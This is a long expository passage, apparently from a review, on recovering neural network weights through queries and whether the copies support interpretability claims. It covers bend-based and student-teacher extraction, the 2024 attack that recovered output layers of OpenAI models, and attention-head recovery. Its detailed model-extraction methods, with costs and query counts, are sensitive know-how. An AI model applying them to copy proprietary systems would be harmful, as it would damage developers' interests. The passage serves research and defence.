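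The rank condition rules out any direction that the readout ignores, so it excludes hidden features like x₁ − x₂ above. The condition is plausible for language models, which often calculate tens of thousands of scores from a few thousand numbers. It can't hold for a digit classifier with 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, because the readout's rank is at most 10. The theorem doesn't cover a language model's middle layers, and Lee and Kondor suggest that weaker or only approximate rules may hold there.

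Separately trained models almost never match exactly, as *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) points out. Lee and Kondor prove that nearly equal scores imply nearly linear alignment, with an error that depends on the readout matrices. Nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee such alignment. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models whose probabilities become arbitrarily close, as measured by KL divergence, while no linear map relates their representations. It also found dissimilar representations in image classifiers that gave high probability to the same labels.

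Part of the reason is that KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a trillion, this adds about 0.00001 to the divergence, although the token's score relative to the likely tokens differs by about 14 between the two models. Someone copying a model would therefore learn more about its final layer by matching scores than by matching probabilities.

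Lee and Kondor's experiments show that models that are not equivalent can agree much more closely on some features than on others. They trained probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and transferred them to Mistral-7B by aligning the two models' activations on the same unlabelled texts. The probe for sentiment scored 0.975 on Qwen and 0.972 on Mistral, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe for jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) fell from 0.974 to 0.669.

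### What the network had before training

Even if we recover every weight exactly, we may not know which features the network learned. Training starts from random weights, and in very wide networks it may barely change them. Theorists call this lazy training, as opposed to rich training, in which the weights change a lot.

Lazy training can work because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a network's output is the sum of 10,000 neurons' contributions, each about 0.01 in size with a random sign. The contributions mostly cancel, so the output's size is typically about 1. If training shifts every contribution in the same direction by 0.0001, about 1% of its size, the output changes by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, which is about as large as the original output.

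When the weights change this little, the output changes by approximately the sum of each weight's change times the output's sensitivity to that weight. The random starting weights determine these sensitivities for each input. Training finds a useful way to combine them, but each neuron still responds to inputs almost as it did before.

What the network learned is then in the difference between its final and starting weights. If a weight moves from 0.532 to 0.537, a perfect recovery returns 0.537, which mostly reflects the random start and doesn't show that training added 0.005. An insider who didn't save the starting weights has the same problem. If the developer started from a public model, an outsider may be better off, because they can subtract that model's weights from the recovered ones.

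It is unclear how lazy ordinary networks are. Goldfeder and colleagues rely on the idea that weights stay close to their starting values, and cite earlier work suggesting that most weights barely move even in rich training. They tested this only indirectly. A network trained for a single pass through the data was easier to recover than networks trained for longer, which fits the idea, but an untrained network was harder to recover because its outputs varied so little. When they gave one candidate copy the original's exact starting weights, it converged no faster, although such candidates were much more likely to converge at all.

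Weight decay also shrinks the random starting values along with everything else in the weights. After enough steps, little of those starting values may remain, and the final weights would then be better evidence of what the network learned.

### Which claims about features a recovery could support

Suppose a bank uses a ReLU network with one hidden layer to assess loans, and an outsider recovers a functionally equivalent copy. If the copy's output bends where an applicant's debts equal their income, the outsider can correctly say that the bank's network has at least one neuron that switches there, and how much this affects the output.

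The outsider can't conclude that the network has no feature for the applicant's age just because the copy has none. An auxiliary feature for age would not affect any current decision, but it could affect later ones if the bank retrained the output weights. Evidence that the bank used strong weight decay would make such a feature less likely but would not rule it out. The outsider also can't say that the network represents two applicants similarly, unless they have some reason to think that its weights are close to the minimum norm.

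Showing that the network learned to compare debts with income during training also requires the starting weights, because a neuron may already have done roughly this before training.

If Lee and Kondor's conditions hold, the outsider could use a functionally equivalent copy of a language model to find out which properties a linear probe can read from the original's final layer. To make similar claims about the middle layers, they would need further reason to think that the copy computes its answers the same way the original does.

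## Experiments that recovered small trained networks from queries

Identifiability theorems assume that someone knows a network's function on every input. Experimenters can make only a limited number of queries, and their computers round numbers. They have still recovered some small networks almost perfectly, using two main methods. The geometric method finds the bends in a ReLU network's output and calculates the weights from them. The student-teacher method trains a second network to imitate the first, in the hope that it will end up with the same weights.

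### Reading a neuron's weights from a bend

Suppose a network has one neuron and computes y = 3·max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1). Where x₁ + 2x₂ is less than 1, the neuron is off and the output stays at 0, so the gradient (the list of slopes, one for each input) is (0, 0). Where x₁ + 2x₂ is greater than 1, raising x₁ by 1 adds 3 to the output and raising x₂ by 1 adds 6, so the gradient is (3, 6). Crossing from the first region to the second therefore changes the gradient by (3, 6), which points in the same direction as the neuron's input weights, (1, 2).

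The position of the bend gives the bias. If we hold x₂ at 0, the output is 0 with a slope of 0 at x₁ = 0, and 9 with a slope of 3 at x₁ = 4. The straight lines through these two points with these slopes meet at x₁ = 1, so the bend is there. The weighted inputs and the bias add up to zero at the bend, so, up to rescaling, the neuron has input weights of (1, 2), a bias of −1 and an output weight of 3.

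In a larger network, a line through the input space crosses many bends. Usually only one neuron switches on or off at each bend, so the change in slope there isolates that neuron's contribution, no matter how many others are active.

### Why signs and depth make this harder

We cannot tell from the jump which side of the boundary the neuron is active on. If the network computed 3·max(0, 1 − x₁ − 2x₂) instead, its gradient would go from (−3, −6) to (0, 0) across the same line, which is also a jump of (3, 6). With one neuron, we can tell them apart by seeing which side is flat. In a larger network, other neurons add slopes on both sides, so we cannot rely on this test.

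Researchers recover a network one layer at a time and need the first layer's activations to find the second layer's weights, so a wrong sign spoils the rest of the recovery. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov treated the problem like breaking a cipher, but their method for finding the signs took time that grew exponentially with the number of neurons. Trying every combination of signs takes 65,536 attempts for 16 neurons and more than 4 billion for 32.

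They nevertheless recovered a digit classifier with about 100,000 weights, using about 3 million queries and less than an hour of computation. The largest error in any weight was about one billionth. Goldfeder and colleagues could not reproduce this, because the published code ran for hours on a network of that size and then crashed.

The deepest network in the 2020 experiments had three hidden layers. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) explains why later attempts got little further. In 2024, Isaac Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a much faster way to determine signs and tested it on a network with eight hidden layers, but they assumed they already knew the weights except for their signs. When another team tried to find those weights in a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, it recovered only six neurons of the fourth layer in 36 hours.

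Neurons in later layers are harder to recover. At any one point on a second-layer neuron's boundary, some first-layer neurons are off, and the bend there doesn't reveal the weights from those neurons. Researchers therefore combine several points. Suppose one point gives the weights (2, 4, ?, 6) and another gives (1, 2, 5, ?). The first two weights have the same ratio in both, so the points probably belong to the same neuron, with weights proportional to (1, 2, 5, 3).

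Liu and colleagues found why this fails in deeper layers. If an earlier layer has only two active neurons at a given input point, the outputs of later layers can vary in only two independent ways near that point, so no number of queries there can determine three weights in a later layer. In one of their networks, only about 6% of the points on fourth-layer boundaries gave a unique answer. They raised the usable share to at least 90% by combining the partial answers from pairs of points.

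The other problem is that points on a deeper neuron's boundary can also fit together and look like a neuron in the layer under study. Liu and colleagues filter out many of these false neurons by checking for bends that the layers recovered so far could not have caused.

### Recovering eight hidden layers

With these improvements, they ran the whole process on three networks with eight hidden layers each. The first was a digit classifier with eight neurons per layer and about 6,800 weights. They recovered 99.7% of the weights that could affect its output, using about 300 million queries and taking less than two hours. The second classified small photographs and had about 25,000 weights. They recovered 99.9% of those that could affect its output in about 19 and a half hours. The third was a digit classifier with 16 neurons per layer. The method failed at its seventh layer, where it found only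 12 of the 16 neurons and recovered those imprecisely.

The copies are worse than the percentages suggest. In the smaller digit classifier, 6,272 of the weights belong to the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. In the fifth through eighth hidden layers, the share recovered was between 85% and 93%.

Liu and colleagues therefore also report coverage, the share of inputs on which none of the missed weights matters. Coverage was about 75% for that classifier, and on roughly the same share of inputs the copy's output was within 0.003% of the original's. They chose these inputs at random, with pixel values from −1,000 to 1,000, so coverage on actual digits could be higher or lower.

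### The weights that recovery misses

Missed weights fall into three groups, depending on when the two neurons that the weight connects are active. Here is a small example with one input, three first-layer neurons and one second-layer neuron:

- a = max(0, x)
- b = max(0, −x)
- c = max(0, x − 5)
- z = max(0, a − 2b + 0.5c − 1)

Neuron z switches on when x passes 1. Neuron b is active only when x is negative, and z is always off then, so the weight of −2 never affects the output and no query can reveal it. Liu and colleagues call such a weight non-effective.

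The weight of 0.5 affects the output when x is above 5, because c and z are both active there. At x = 7, for example, z is 7, but it would be 6 without this weight. However, c is off at x = 1, where z bends, so that bend gives no information about the 0.5. Such a weight is called unreachable because of this limit of the method, even though the output depends on it. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, look for unreachable weights in the bends of neurons one layer further on.

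With more inputs, z's boundary would be a line or a surface, and c might be active on only a small part of it. The method could still find the weight between them, but it might need a great many queries.

Liu and colleagues counted all three kinds. For these counts, they gave their method the correct weights of all earlier layers, so errors could not build up from layer to layer.

| Network | Boundary points used | Non-effective | Unreachable | Query-intensive | Coverage |
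|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 8 neurons per layer | 3,000 | 98 | 5 | 18 | 91.75% |
| Digits, 8 neurons per layer | 3,000 | 104 | 8 | 11 | 74.12% |
| Digits, 8 neurons per layer | 6,000 | 102 | 8 | 5 | 74.78% |
| Digits, 16 neurons per layer | 3,000 | 130 | 0 | 25 | 71.35% |
| Digits, 16 neurons per layer | 6,000 | 96 | 0 | 7 | 79.53% |

Most of the missed weights could not affect the output. In the smaller digit classifier, they make up nearly a quarter of the weights after the first layer. Someone reading the original weights might mistake them for working connections, so a copy without them could be easier to interpret.

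With 3,000 points, the method missed 19 of the weights that could affect the smaller digit classifier's output. These were about 0.3% of all such weights, but at least one of them was in use on 26% of inputs. Doubling the number of points more than halved the number of missing query-intensive weights but barely changed the share of inputs that used a missing weight, because the eight unreachable weights were still missing. For someone looking for a hidden trigger, which weights are missing could matter more than how many.

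### Recovery from labels, and without a known architecture

Liu and colleagues assumed that each query returns the network's raw scores to high precision, but many services return only a label, such as "dog" or "cat". The boundary between two labels also bends where a neuron switches, so its shape still carries information about the weights. Finding the boundary takes far more queries, though, because each answer shows only which side of it an input is on.

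Ito and colleagues found an efficient way to determine signs from this shape. A neuron's weights help set the direction of the boundary between labels only on the side where the neuron is active. At many points, the researchers compared the boundary's direction on each side with the neuron's weights. In a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, this gave the right sign for 506 of 510 neurons, compared with 337 for an older method using the same points. Both methods started with weights that were accurate except for their signs.

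They then ran the whole process, using only labels, on four networks with 16 neurons per layer. It took about 5 billion queries for each network with four hidden layers and about 106 billion for each with six. The copies gave the same label as the originals on these shares of 100,000 test inputs:

- digits, four hidden layers: 98.5%
- digits, six hidden layers: 99.9%
- clothing, four hidden layers: 100.0%
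- clothing, six hidden layers: 99.7%

The test inputs were random noise, not images. The recovery also left out neurons that were active on at most 1% of noise inputs. A neuron that responds to a closed loop might almost never switch on for noise but often switch on for a 6 or an 8. The agreement rates therefore don't show that the copies contain every feature that matters for real digits.

All of these experiments assumed a known architecture. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* describes two ways to check a guess about a layer's width. If the layer has three neurons and the guess is five, the weights recovered for the next layer end in two zeros, because the two nonexistent neurons contribute nothing. The second check uses pairs of inputs that should give equal outputs if the guess is right, but almost never do if it is too low.

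The researchers found the correct architecture for every network they tested, and they give detailed results for six. The largest had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons each and about 55,000 weights. The faster of their two methods took 44 minutes on it, and the copy's outputs were off by at most about 0.00000001. They report error bounds like this one instead of agreement rates. On three of the smaller networks, one method used the correct signs instead of recovering them, so those runs were not complete recoveries.

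### Training students that contain the teacher

The geometric method relies on sharp bends in the activation function, which smooth functions such as tanh don't have. The student-teacher method works with both kinds of function. The student network starts with random weights and learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs, the same way networks learn other tasks.

A student the same size as the teacher often gets stuck during training. Martinelli and colleagues trained 20 four-neuron students to imitate a four-neuron teacher, and none of them matched it. Wider students have many more ways to match the teacher exactly, so training is more likely to find one. The researchers usually made their students four times as wide as the teacher.

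A wide student that matches the teacher perfectly must contain a copy of each teacher neuron, up to sign or scaling. It may also contain duplicates, neurons that cancel each other and neurons that contribute only a constant.

To separate copies of the teacher's neurons from superfluous ones, Martinelli and colleagues train several students from different random starts and group hidden neurons with similar input weights. Copies of a teacher neuron appear across students and form a large cluster, while superfluous neurons don't, because their input weights vary from student to student. The researchers replace each large cluster with one neuron and then train the smaller network a little more. This procedure, called Expand-and-Cluster, doesn't require knowing how many neurons the teacher has.

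They tested the procedure on 150 artificial teacher networks designed to be difficult. It recovered 118 of them, 111 with the right number of neurons. The hardest teachers had many neurons for each input. The procedure also worked on image classifiers with one hidden layer of up to 256 neurons, and on a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 30 neurons, although the recovered version had four extra neurons in its last hidden layer.

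The recovered number of neurons was less reliable in some ReLU networks. The method recovered about 123 neurons from a photograph classifier that had 64. Someone who didn't know the true size could mistake the extra neurons for features the network had learned. The clusters also don't determine which side of its boundary each ReLU neuron is active on. The researchers correct for any wrong choices by adding a linear term, which restores the function but not necessarily the original features.

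### Low error with the wrong weights

Beiser and colleagues used the same procedure on the 512-neuron teacher described earlier, whose students matched it closely on 60,000 digits but had the wrong weights. The students' average squared error was about 0.0001, compared with about 0.000001 for a 256-neuron teacher that the procedure could recover. Without that comparison, the larger error might have looked like success.

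The researchers then tripled the number of queries to 180,000 by altering the digits. Flipping the images or adding ordinary noise did not solve the problem. Rotating the images reduced the average cosine distance between recovered and original neurons to 0.0175, where 0 is a perfect match. But the worst neuron still had a distance of 0.87, so its direction was almost completely wrong. A researcher who saw only the average could have unknowingly based an explanation on this badly recovered neuron.

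Beiser and colleagues suspected that the altered images hardly changed the input to the teacher's neurons. Ordinary noise raises some pixels and lowers others, so its effects mostly cancel. Suppose a neuron gives each of the 784 pixels a weight of 0.1. Changing every pixel by a random amount between −1 and 1 typically changes the neuron's total input by about 1.6, while random amounts between 0 and 1 raise it by about 39. Real neurons have both positive and negative weights, so the difference between the two kinds of noise is usually smaller.

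They therefore made two noisy versions of each digit, one with every pixel raised by a random amount and one with every pixel lowered. The recovery succeeded with these queries. The average cosine distance fell to about 0.00000003, and even the worst neuron's distance was about 0.0000003.

This fix was not enough when the 512-neuron teacher had trained on only 5,000 digits and the queries had to start from those same digits. The researchers then also made new images by stitching together patches from nine different digits, which let them recover about 407,000 weights.

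These results suggest that the choice of queries matters as much as their number.

### A committee that chooses the queries

Goldfeder and colleagues chose queries using a committee of students that had the same architecture as the teacher but started with different random weights. Their method searches for inputs on which the students' outputs differ most, queries the teacher on those inputs, trains every student on the teacher's outputs, and repeats.

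Querying the teacher on an input where all the students agree is unlikely to help much. Suppose the teacher and one student compute the distance between two numbers, x₁ and x₂, while another student computes max(0, x₁ − x₂). Both students output 2 for (5, 3), so querying that pair wouldn't show which student is right. For (3, 5) they output 2 and 0, so the teacher's answer would.

The researchers divide each student's outputs by their total size before comparing them. Searching for large differences in the original outputs did not work, because the search found inputs that made all the outputs bigger. If two students output (1, 3) and (2, 2), dividing gives (0.25, 0.75) and (0.5, 0.5), which differ by 0.5 in total. Multiplying all the original outputs by 100 leaves this difference unchanged.

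The researchers tried to recover a digit classifier with 128 hidden neurons from 550,000 queries, and their accuracy depended heavily on the choice of inputs. The largest error in any weight was more than 3 with random inputs, but 0.000044 with the committee's inputs. Even late in the process, the committee's inputs looked like random noise to a human.

The method recovered networks trained for 5 to 5,000 passes through the data, on five image datasets and with six training methods. The largest network had 3,072 inputs, 512 hidden neurons, 100 outputs and about 1.6 million weights. Recovering it took 5.5 million queries, and the largest error in any weight was 0.000092. The deepest network had five hidden layers. Recovering it took 3.3 million queries, and the largest error was about 0.0001. All the copies gave the same classification as the originals on every digit tested.

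These successes depended on knowing the exact architecture and on the assumptions about training described earlier. The networks also used LeakyReLU, which lets through a small fraction of a negative value instead of replacing it with zero, so a neuron's output still varies when its input is negative. The method worked less well with ordinary ReLU.

In the experiments Goldfeder and colleagues present, the method succeeded at least two thirds of the time. It worked best on networks whose layers narrow gradually towards the output. Narrow, deep networks were much harder to recover, even when they had fewer weights, and the method sometimes failed on them. The size of the largest recovered network is therefore a poor guide to which networks the method can handle.

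### Telling success from failure

Someone recovering a private network can't compare the result with the original weights, so Goldfeder and colleagues propose two other signs of success. Several students reach almost identical weights, and their error on the queries becomes very small, often around 0.0000000001. In their experiments, every successful run showed both signs and every failed run showed neither.

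The students start from different random weights, so any weight the queries don't determine would normally differ between students. If the students agree, the queries probably determine the weights. A low error alone doesn't show this, as the results for the 512-neuron teacher show.

These tests also make the failures less of a problem, because someone who sees that a run has failed can start again with new random weights. Restarting may not help if the network's shape caused the failure.

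The average error in the weights usually falls quickly, but a few weights take far longer to converge, and in the most common kind of failure they never do. Biases also converge more slowly than other weights. Goldfeder and colleagues suggest this is because the inputs don't multiply the biases, which makes the biases harder to determine with queries.

### What the recovered weights revealed about features

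None of these experiments set out to explain what a recovered neuron responds to. The closest is a set of pictures by Goldfeder and colleagues showing how much error remains in the weights connected to each pixel. Early in the recovery, the errors were largest near the centre of the image, where most of a digit's strokes are. The researchers took this to mean that the network's most complex weights are there. That is a plausible observation about which part of the image the network relies on, but it doesn't identify the patterns the network detects there. The researchers also needed the original weights to measure the errors.

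Martinelli and colleagues describe the role of each hidden neuron in a student network, for example as a copy of a teacher neuron or as part of a group whose contributions cancel out. These descriptions explain the student in terms of the teacher, but they don't explain the teacher's neurons.

The geometric experiments revealed some facts about the networks' structure. In the smaller digit classifier that Liu and colleagues recovered, only six of the eight neurons in the fifth hidden layer switched between on and off in the region they searched. Ito and colleagues also found neurons that were never active. Knowing this could save an interpretability researcher some work, but it does not explain how a network recognises a 7.

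The experimenters had trained or built most of these networks themselves, so they could have studied the original weights. Most of the experimenters had aims other than interpretability, so the lack of findings about features doesn't show that recovered weights are useless for that purpose.

In the best cases, precision shouldn't be an obstacle either. In the deepest network that Goldfeder and colleagues recovered, the average error in a first-layer weight was about 0.0000012. Even if all 784 errors in a typical neuron had the same sign, its total input would change by only about 0.001 on an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, so its activations would be almost identical to the original's.

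In a direct test, one group of researchers would explain a recovered network while another independently explained the original. For a copy this accurate, any differences between their explanations would probably come from the researchers. The test would be more informative for copies with missing weights or extra neurons. Nobody has yet measured how much such errors would mislead someone trying to understand the original.

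## Partial recovery of attention layers and commercial language models

The largest network that Goldfeder and colleagues recovered had about 1.6 million weights and accepted any list of numbers as input. Commercial language models have billions of weights, accept only text, and contain attention and normalisation layers that the geometric method can't handle. Even so, researchers have recovered one layer of some commercial models almost completely, because that layer leaves a simple pattern in the outputs.

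### How output scores reveal the last layer

A language model computes its scores for the next token by multiplying its final hidden vector, h, by its readout (or output) matrix, W. W has one row for each token, called that token's word vector. h has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens. In the smallest LLaMA model, for example, 4,096 hidden numbers produce 32,000 scores.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four words and hidden vectors of two numbers. Here are its scores for three prompts:

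| Word | Word vector | Prompt A, h = (1, 2) | Prompt B, h = (3, 1) | Prompt C, h = (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| woman | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| king | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| queen | (1, 2) | 5 | 5 | 10 |

An outsider sees only the scores. Prompt C's scores are the sum of A's and B's, and every other prompt's scores would also be some mixture of A's and B's. Only two of the score lists are independent, so the hidden vector has two numbers.

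Real scores contain rounding errors, so researchers look for a sudden drop in the scores' singular values, which measure variation in each independent direction. For Pythia-1.4B, a public model with a hidden width of 2,048, the biggest drop came after the 2,047th value.

The scores also give a version of W. If we use each word's scores on prompts A and B as its vector, we get (1, 3) for "man", (2, 1) for "woman", (4, 7) for "king" and (5, 5) for "queen". The matrix with these vectors as rows equals W multiplied by an invertible matrix G, whose columns are the two hidden vectors. The outsider doesn't know G, and other prompts would have given a different G.

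### The 2024 attack on OpenAI's models

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this pattern on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. They found hidden widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. Recovering the output matrix, up to an unknown G, cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. They also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that recovering the output matrix would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other.

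To check the matrices, they chose the G that best lined up each recovered matrix with the real one. The typical error per weight was then 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. In tests on public models, random weights gave an error of about 0.02.

The method measures in how many directions a model's hidden vectors vary noticeably, which can differ from how many numbers each vector contains. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 rather than 768, because the model's 768-number hidden vectors hardly vary in the other 11 directions.

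Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same pattern and estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096. They argued that providers could keep the leak as a feature because it lets customers check which model they are getting.

OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder. According to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to token probabilities by October 2025, and only for a few models and through workarounds.

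Even a service that returns some probabilities may leave much of the model's output distribution unknown. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a small Qwen model they had trained on maths problems. Tokens outside the 20 most likely held 17.6% of the probability on average, and someone who saw only the top 20 couldn't tell how the model divided that share among the other 150,000 or so tokens.

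These limits do less to stop people from copying a model's skills, because they have little need for its weights to do so. Nie and colleagues trained student models on the maths model's outputs and measured how much of its improvement over the original Qwen model the students gained. The students gained 12% of that improvement when trained on the top scores, 56% on complete scores and 96% on the model's written solutions.

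### What the recovered layer says about features

In the four-word model, "king" minus "man" is (1, 1), and so is "queen" minus "woman". In the recovered version, both differences are (3, 4). They still match because G changes both in the same way. G preserves any linear relation between word vectors for the same reason.

The recovered vectors don't preserve lengths or angles. The original vectors for "man" and "woman" both have length 1 and are at right angles, while the recovered ones have lengths of about 3.2 and 2.2 and are 45 degrees apart. Nearest neighbours can change too. "King" was originally equally far from "man" and "queen", but after recovery it is more than twice as far from "man" as from "queen". A researcher who grouped words by distance could therefore find clusters that the model doesn't have.

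As with Lee and Kondor's pairs of models, claims about single neurons in the original model don't hold for the recovered one. The score for "woman" depends on only one hidden number in the original model but on both in the recovered one.

The relations that survive were already visible in the scores. On every prompt, the score for "king" minus the score for "man" equals the score for "queen" minus the score for "woman": 3 on prompt A, 4 on prompt B and 7 on prompt C. Many relations also hold whatever the model has learned, because 32,000 word vectors of 4,096 numbers each must have at least 27,904 independent linear relations. A relation between four words may reflect something about meaning, but one that involves thousands of words probably doesn't.

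The outsider can also use the recovered matrix to turn any list of scores back into a hidden vector, up to the same unknown mixing, and then train linear probes on these vectors, as Lee and Kondor's theorem would suggest. But a probe on the full list of scores could find the same properties, so the recovered layer mainly makes the data more compact.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that a model's top few dozen scores carry much of the information in its hidden states, including attributes that the query didn't ask about. Probes could predict many of these attributes better than chance, sometimes from only the top 20 scores and 100 examples.

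An outsider can sometimes recover lengths and angles as well. Most language models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, so all hidden vectors lie on a sphere. The unknown mixing stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid. With enough outputs, the outsider can work out the ellipsoid's shape and undo the stretching, which leaves only an unknown rotation or reflection. The lengths and angles are then correct for the output matrix combined with the rescaling layer's weights.

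Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on Pythia-14M, a very small model, but considered it impractical for large ones. A model with a width of 4,096 would require about 8.4 million complete lists of scores, compared with a little over 4,096 for the basic method. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) repeated it almost perfectly on an artificial model with a width of 64. The error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise added to the scores, but the width was still correct.

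No one can determine the remaining rotation from outputs alone. Carlini and colleagues proved that rotating the hidden vector throughout a transformer, and adjusting the other layers to compensate, leaves every output unchanged. The outputs therefore can't show what an individual neuron in the final hidden vector responds to.

### Going below the last layer

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to a second layer, because the earlier layers are not linear. Khilar argues that part of the problem is identifiability. In one artificial model, each input to a layer had 64 numbers, but the inputs varied in only 8 directions. As a result, 1,792 of the 2,048 degrees of freedom in the layer's first weight matrix had no effect on any output. This proportion, 87.5%, comes from the way Khilar built the model, and the inputs to real layers may vary in many more directions. But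 in any model, we can't recover how a layer would treat inputs that it never receives.

Another approach is to look for patterns in longer outputs. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) made tables with a row for each prompt and columns for the scores after many possible continuations. Each row was approximately a mixture of a much smaller number of rows, a pattern that the structure of the last layer doesn't explain. The researchers could also generate a coherent response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

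The relations between prompts were similar across different language models, so we may learn more from them about language, or about what such models have in common, than about the mechanisms of a particular model.

A second paper by Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, gave an efficient algorithm for copying any model with a strong enough pattern of this kind. A simplified version learned to write readable sentences from TinyStories-8M, a small model of children's stories. The algorithm's guarantee requires the error to fall quickly as the copy gets more dimensions, but in the public model they measured, halving the error would take about 1,000 times as many dimensions.

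The copy also has a different architecture from the original. It updates a hidden vector with one matrix per token and has no attention heads, so even a perfect copy would not contain the transformer's weights.

### Recovering a single attention head

Theorists have made more progress on attention layers studied in isolation. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) considers one head that reads a sequence of vectors, each with d numbers, and outputs a single number. A matrix M, the product of the head's query and key matrices, determines how much attention each position gets. A vector v determines each position's value, and the output is the attention-weighted average of these values.

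If the sequence has only one position, that position gets all the attention, so the layer outputs that position's value. Querying the layer with d such sequences reveals v.

Sequences with two positions reveal M. Suppose the positions have values of 10 and 0, and the output is 7.31. The first position then receives 73.1% of the attention, so its score is higher than the second's by ln(0.731/0.269), or about 1. This difference gives one linear equation in the entries of M, and d² suitable queries give enough equations to solve for all of them.

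The whole procedure takes d² + d queries, or 16,512 if d is 128. When the head's query and key vectors have only r entries, with r much smaller than d, a number of queries proportional to r × d is enough. The method works whenever v is not zero, and it tolerates small errors in the outputs if M and v meet some conditions on their size.

### Several heads and a ReLU layer

When a layer has several heads, the outsider sees only the sum of their outputs. Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that two heads with the same M compute the same attention weights, so only the sum of their v vectors affects the output. For example, two such heads with v vectors of (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same output as one head with the same M and a v vector of (1, 1).

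Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, therefore merge such heads and recover the rest. Each query is one vector followed by m copies of another. As m grows, each head's attention to the first vector falls at its own rate. Suppose two heads contribute 1/(m + 1) and 4/(m + 4) after we subtract the output for the repeated vector alone. The outsider sees sums of 1.3, 1, 0.821… and 0.7 for m = 1 to 4. If these four sums are exact, only one pair of fractions of this form fits them. Further queries show which fractions belong to the same head.

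With H distinct heads, this takes exactly 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries. In the largest test, with eight heads and d = 128, Kim and Kim recovered all 132,096 numbers in the M matrices and v vectors using 524,273 queries.

Both papers also consider a one-layer transformer, in which a ReLU layer without biases follows the attention layer. If we reverse the sign of every input, the attention stays the same but the total input to each ReLU neuron changes sign. Subtracting the new output from the original cancels the effect of ReLU. For a neuron with a total input of 3, the difference is 3 − 0 = 3, and for a total input of −2, it is 0 − 2 = −2. The resulting function is linear after the attention step, so the methods above can recover the attention heads.

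Bhattamishra and colleagues need a separate algorithm to learn the ReLU layer. Kim and Kim don't need one, but they assume that the outsider knows the number of heads and neurons, that no two neurons respond along the same direction, and that the neurons' contributions don't coincide in certain ways. They prove that their method finishes after a finite number of queries, but they don't give an upper limit on that number.

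The recovered transformer is functionally equivalent to the original, but it may have up to 2m + 2 ReLU neurons if the original had m. Because max(0, z) is half of z plus half of its absolute value, the construction can turn one original neuron into two that are active on opposite sides of a boundary. A researcher could trust what this copy shows about the attention heads, up to merging, but its ReLU neurons might not match the original features.

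### The distance to a full language model

These theorems assume that the outsider can feed in any vectors. A commercial model accepts only tokens, which it converts into vectors that the outsider doesn't know. The method for the ReLU layer requires feeding in the negative of an input, but the outsider can't type in the negative of a word. In a deep model, the later attention layers receive the output of earlier layers, so the outsider can't choose those inputs directly.

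Limited precision is another serious obstacle. Kim and Kim's successful tests used outputs with 180 digits. When they rounded the outputs to ordinary double precision, about 16 digits, the method recovered two heads with d = 3 in 99 of 100 runs. It succeeded in one of 100 runs with four heads and in none with eight. The most precise scores that Carlini and colleagues obtained from a language model were accurate to 23 bits, or about seven digits.

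The models in these theorems also lack the normalisation and skip connections of real transformers. A 7-billion-weight model has about 53,000 times as many weights as the biggest attention layer that Kim and Kim recovered. Khilar noted in June 2026 that nobody had extended the 2024 attack past a single layer. Outsiders still need a developer to give them access to study the middle layers of its commercial model.

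## Case studies in which every weight was known and explanations still differed

Researchers who train a small network themselves know every weight exactly, but that doesn't guarantee they will agree on how to explain it. In one well-studied case, two teams reached different explanations of the same kind of network, even though the networks had only one hidden layer and the researchers fully understood the task.

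### The task

Three cards lie in a row, A B C. One shuffle swaps the cards in the first two positions, and another swaps the cards in the last two. Doing the first and then the second gives B A C and then B C A. The opposite order gives A C B and then C A B, so the order of the shuffles matters. There are six possible shuffles, including the one that changes nothing. Every shuffle can be undone, and any two in a row have the same effect as one of the six. Mathematicians call such a collection a group.

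The network receives two shuffles and has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Most of the experiments used five cards, which can be shuffled in 120 ways. These shuffles form a group called S5, and there are 14,400 ordered pairs of them. The inputs are only labels, so the network has to learn how the shuffles combine. It scores all 120 possible answers and picks the one with the highest score.

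We can replace shuffles with numbers or matrices that combine in the same way. Mathematicians call this a representation of the group, which is a different use of the word from a network's hidden representation. One example is the sign, which is 1 for a shuffle made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. Two swaps in a row make an even shuffle, and their signs multiply to −1 × −1 = 1, as they should. But the three odd shuffles of three cards all have the sign −1, so the sign isn't enough to identify which one was used.

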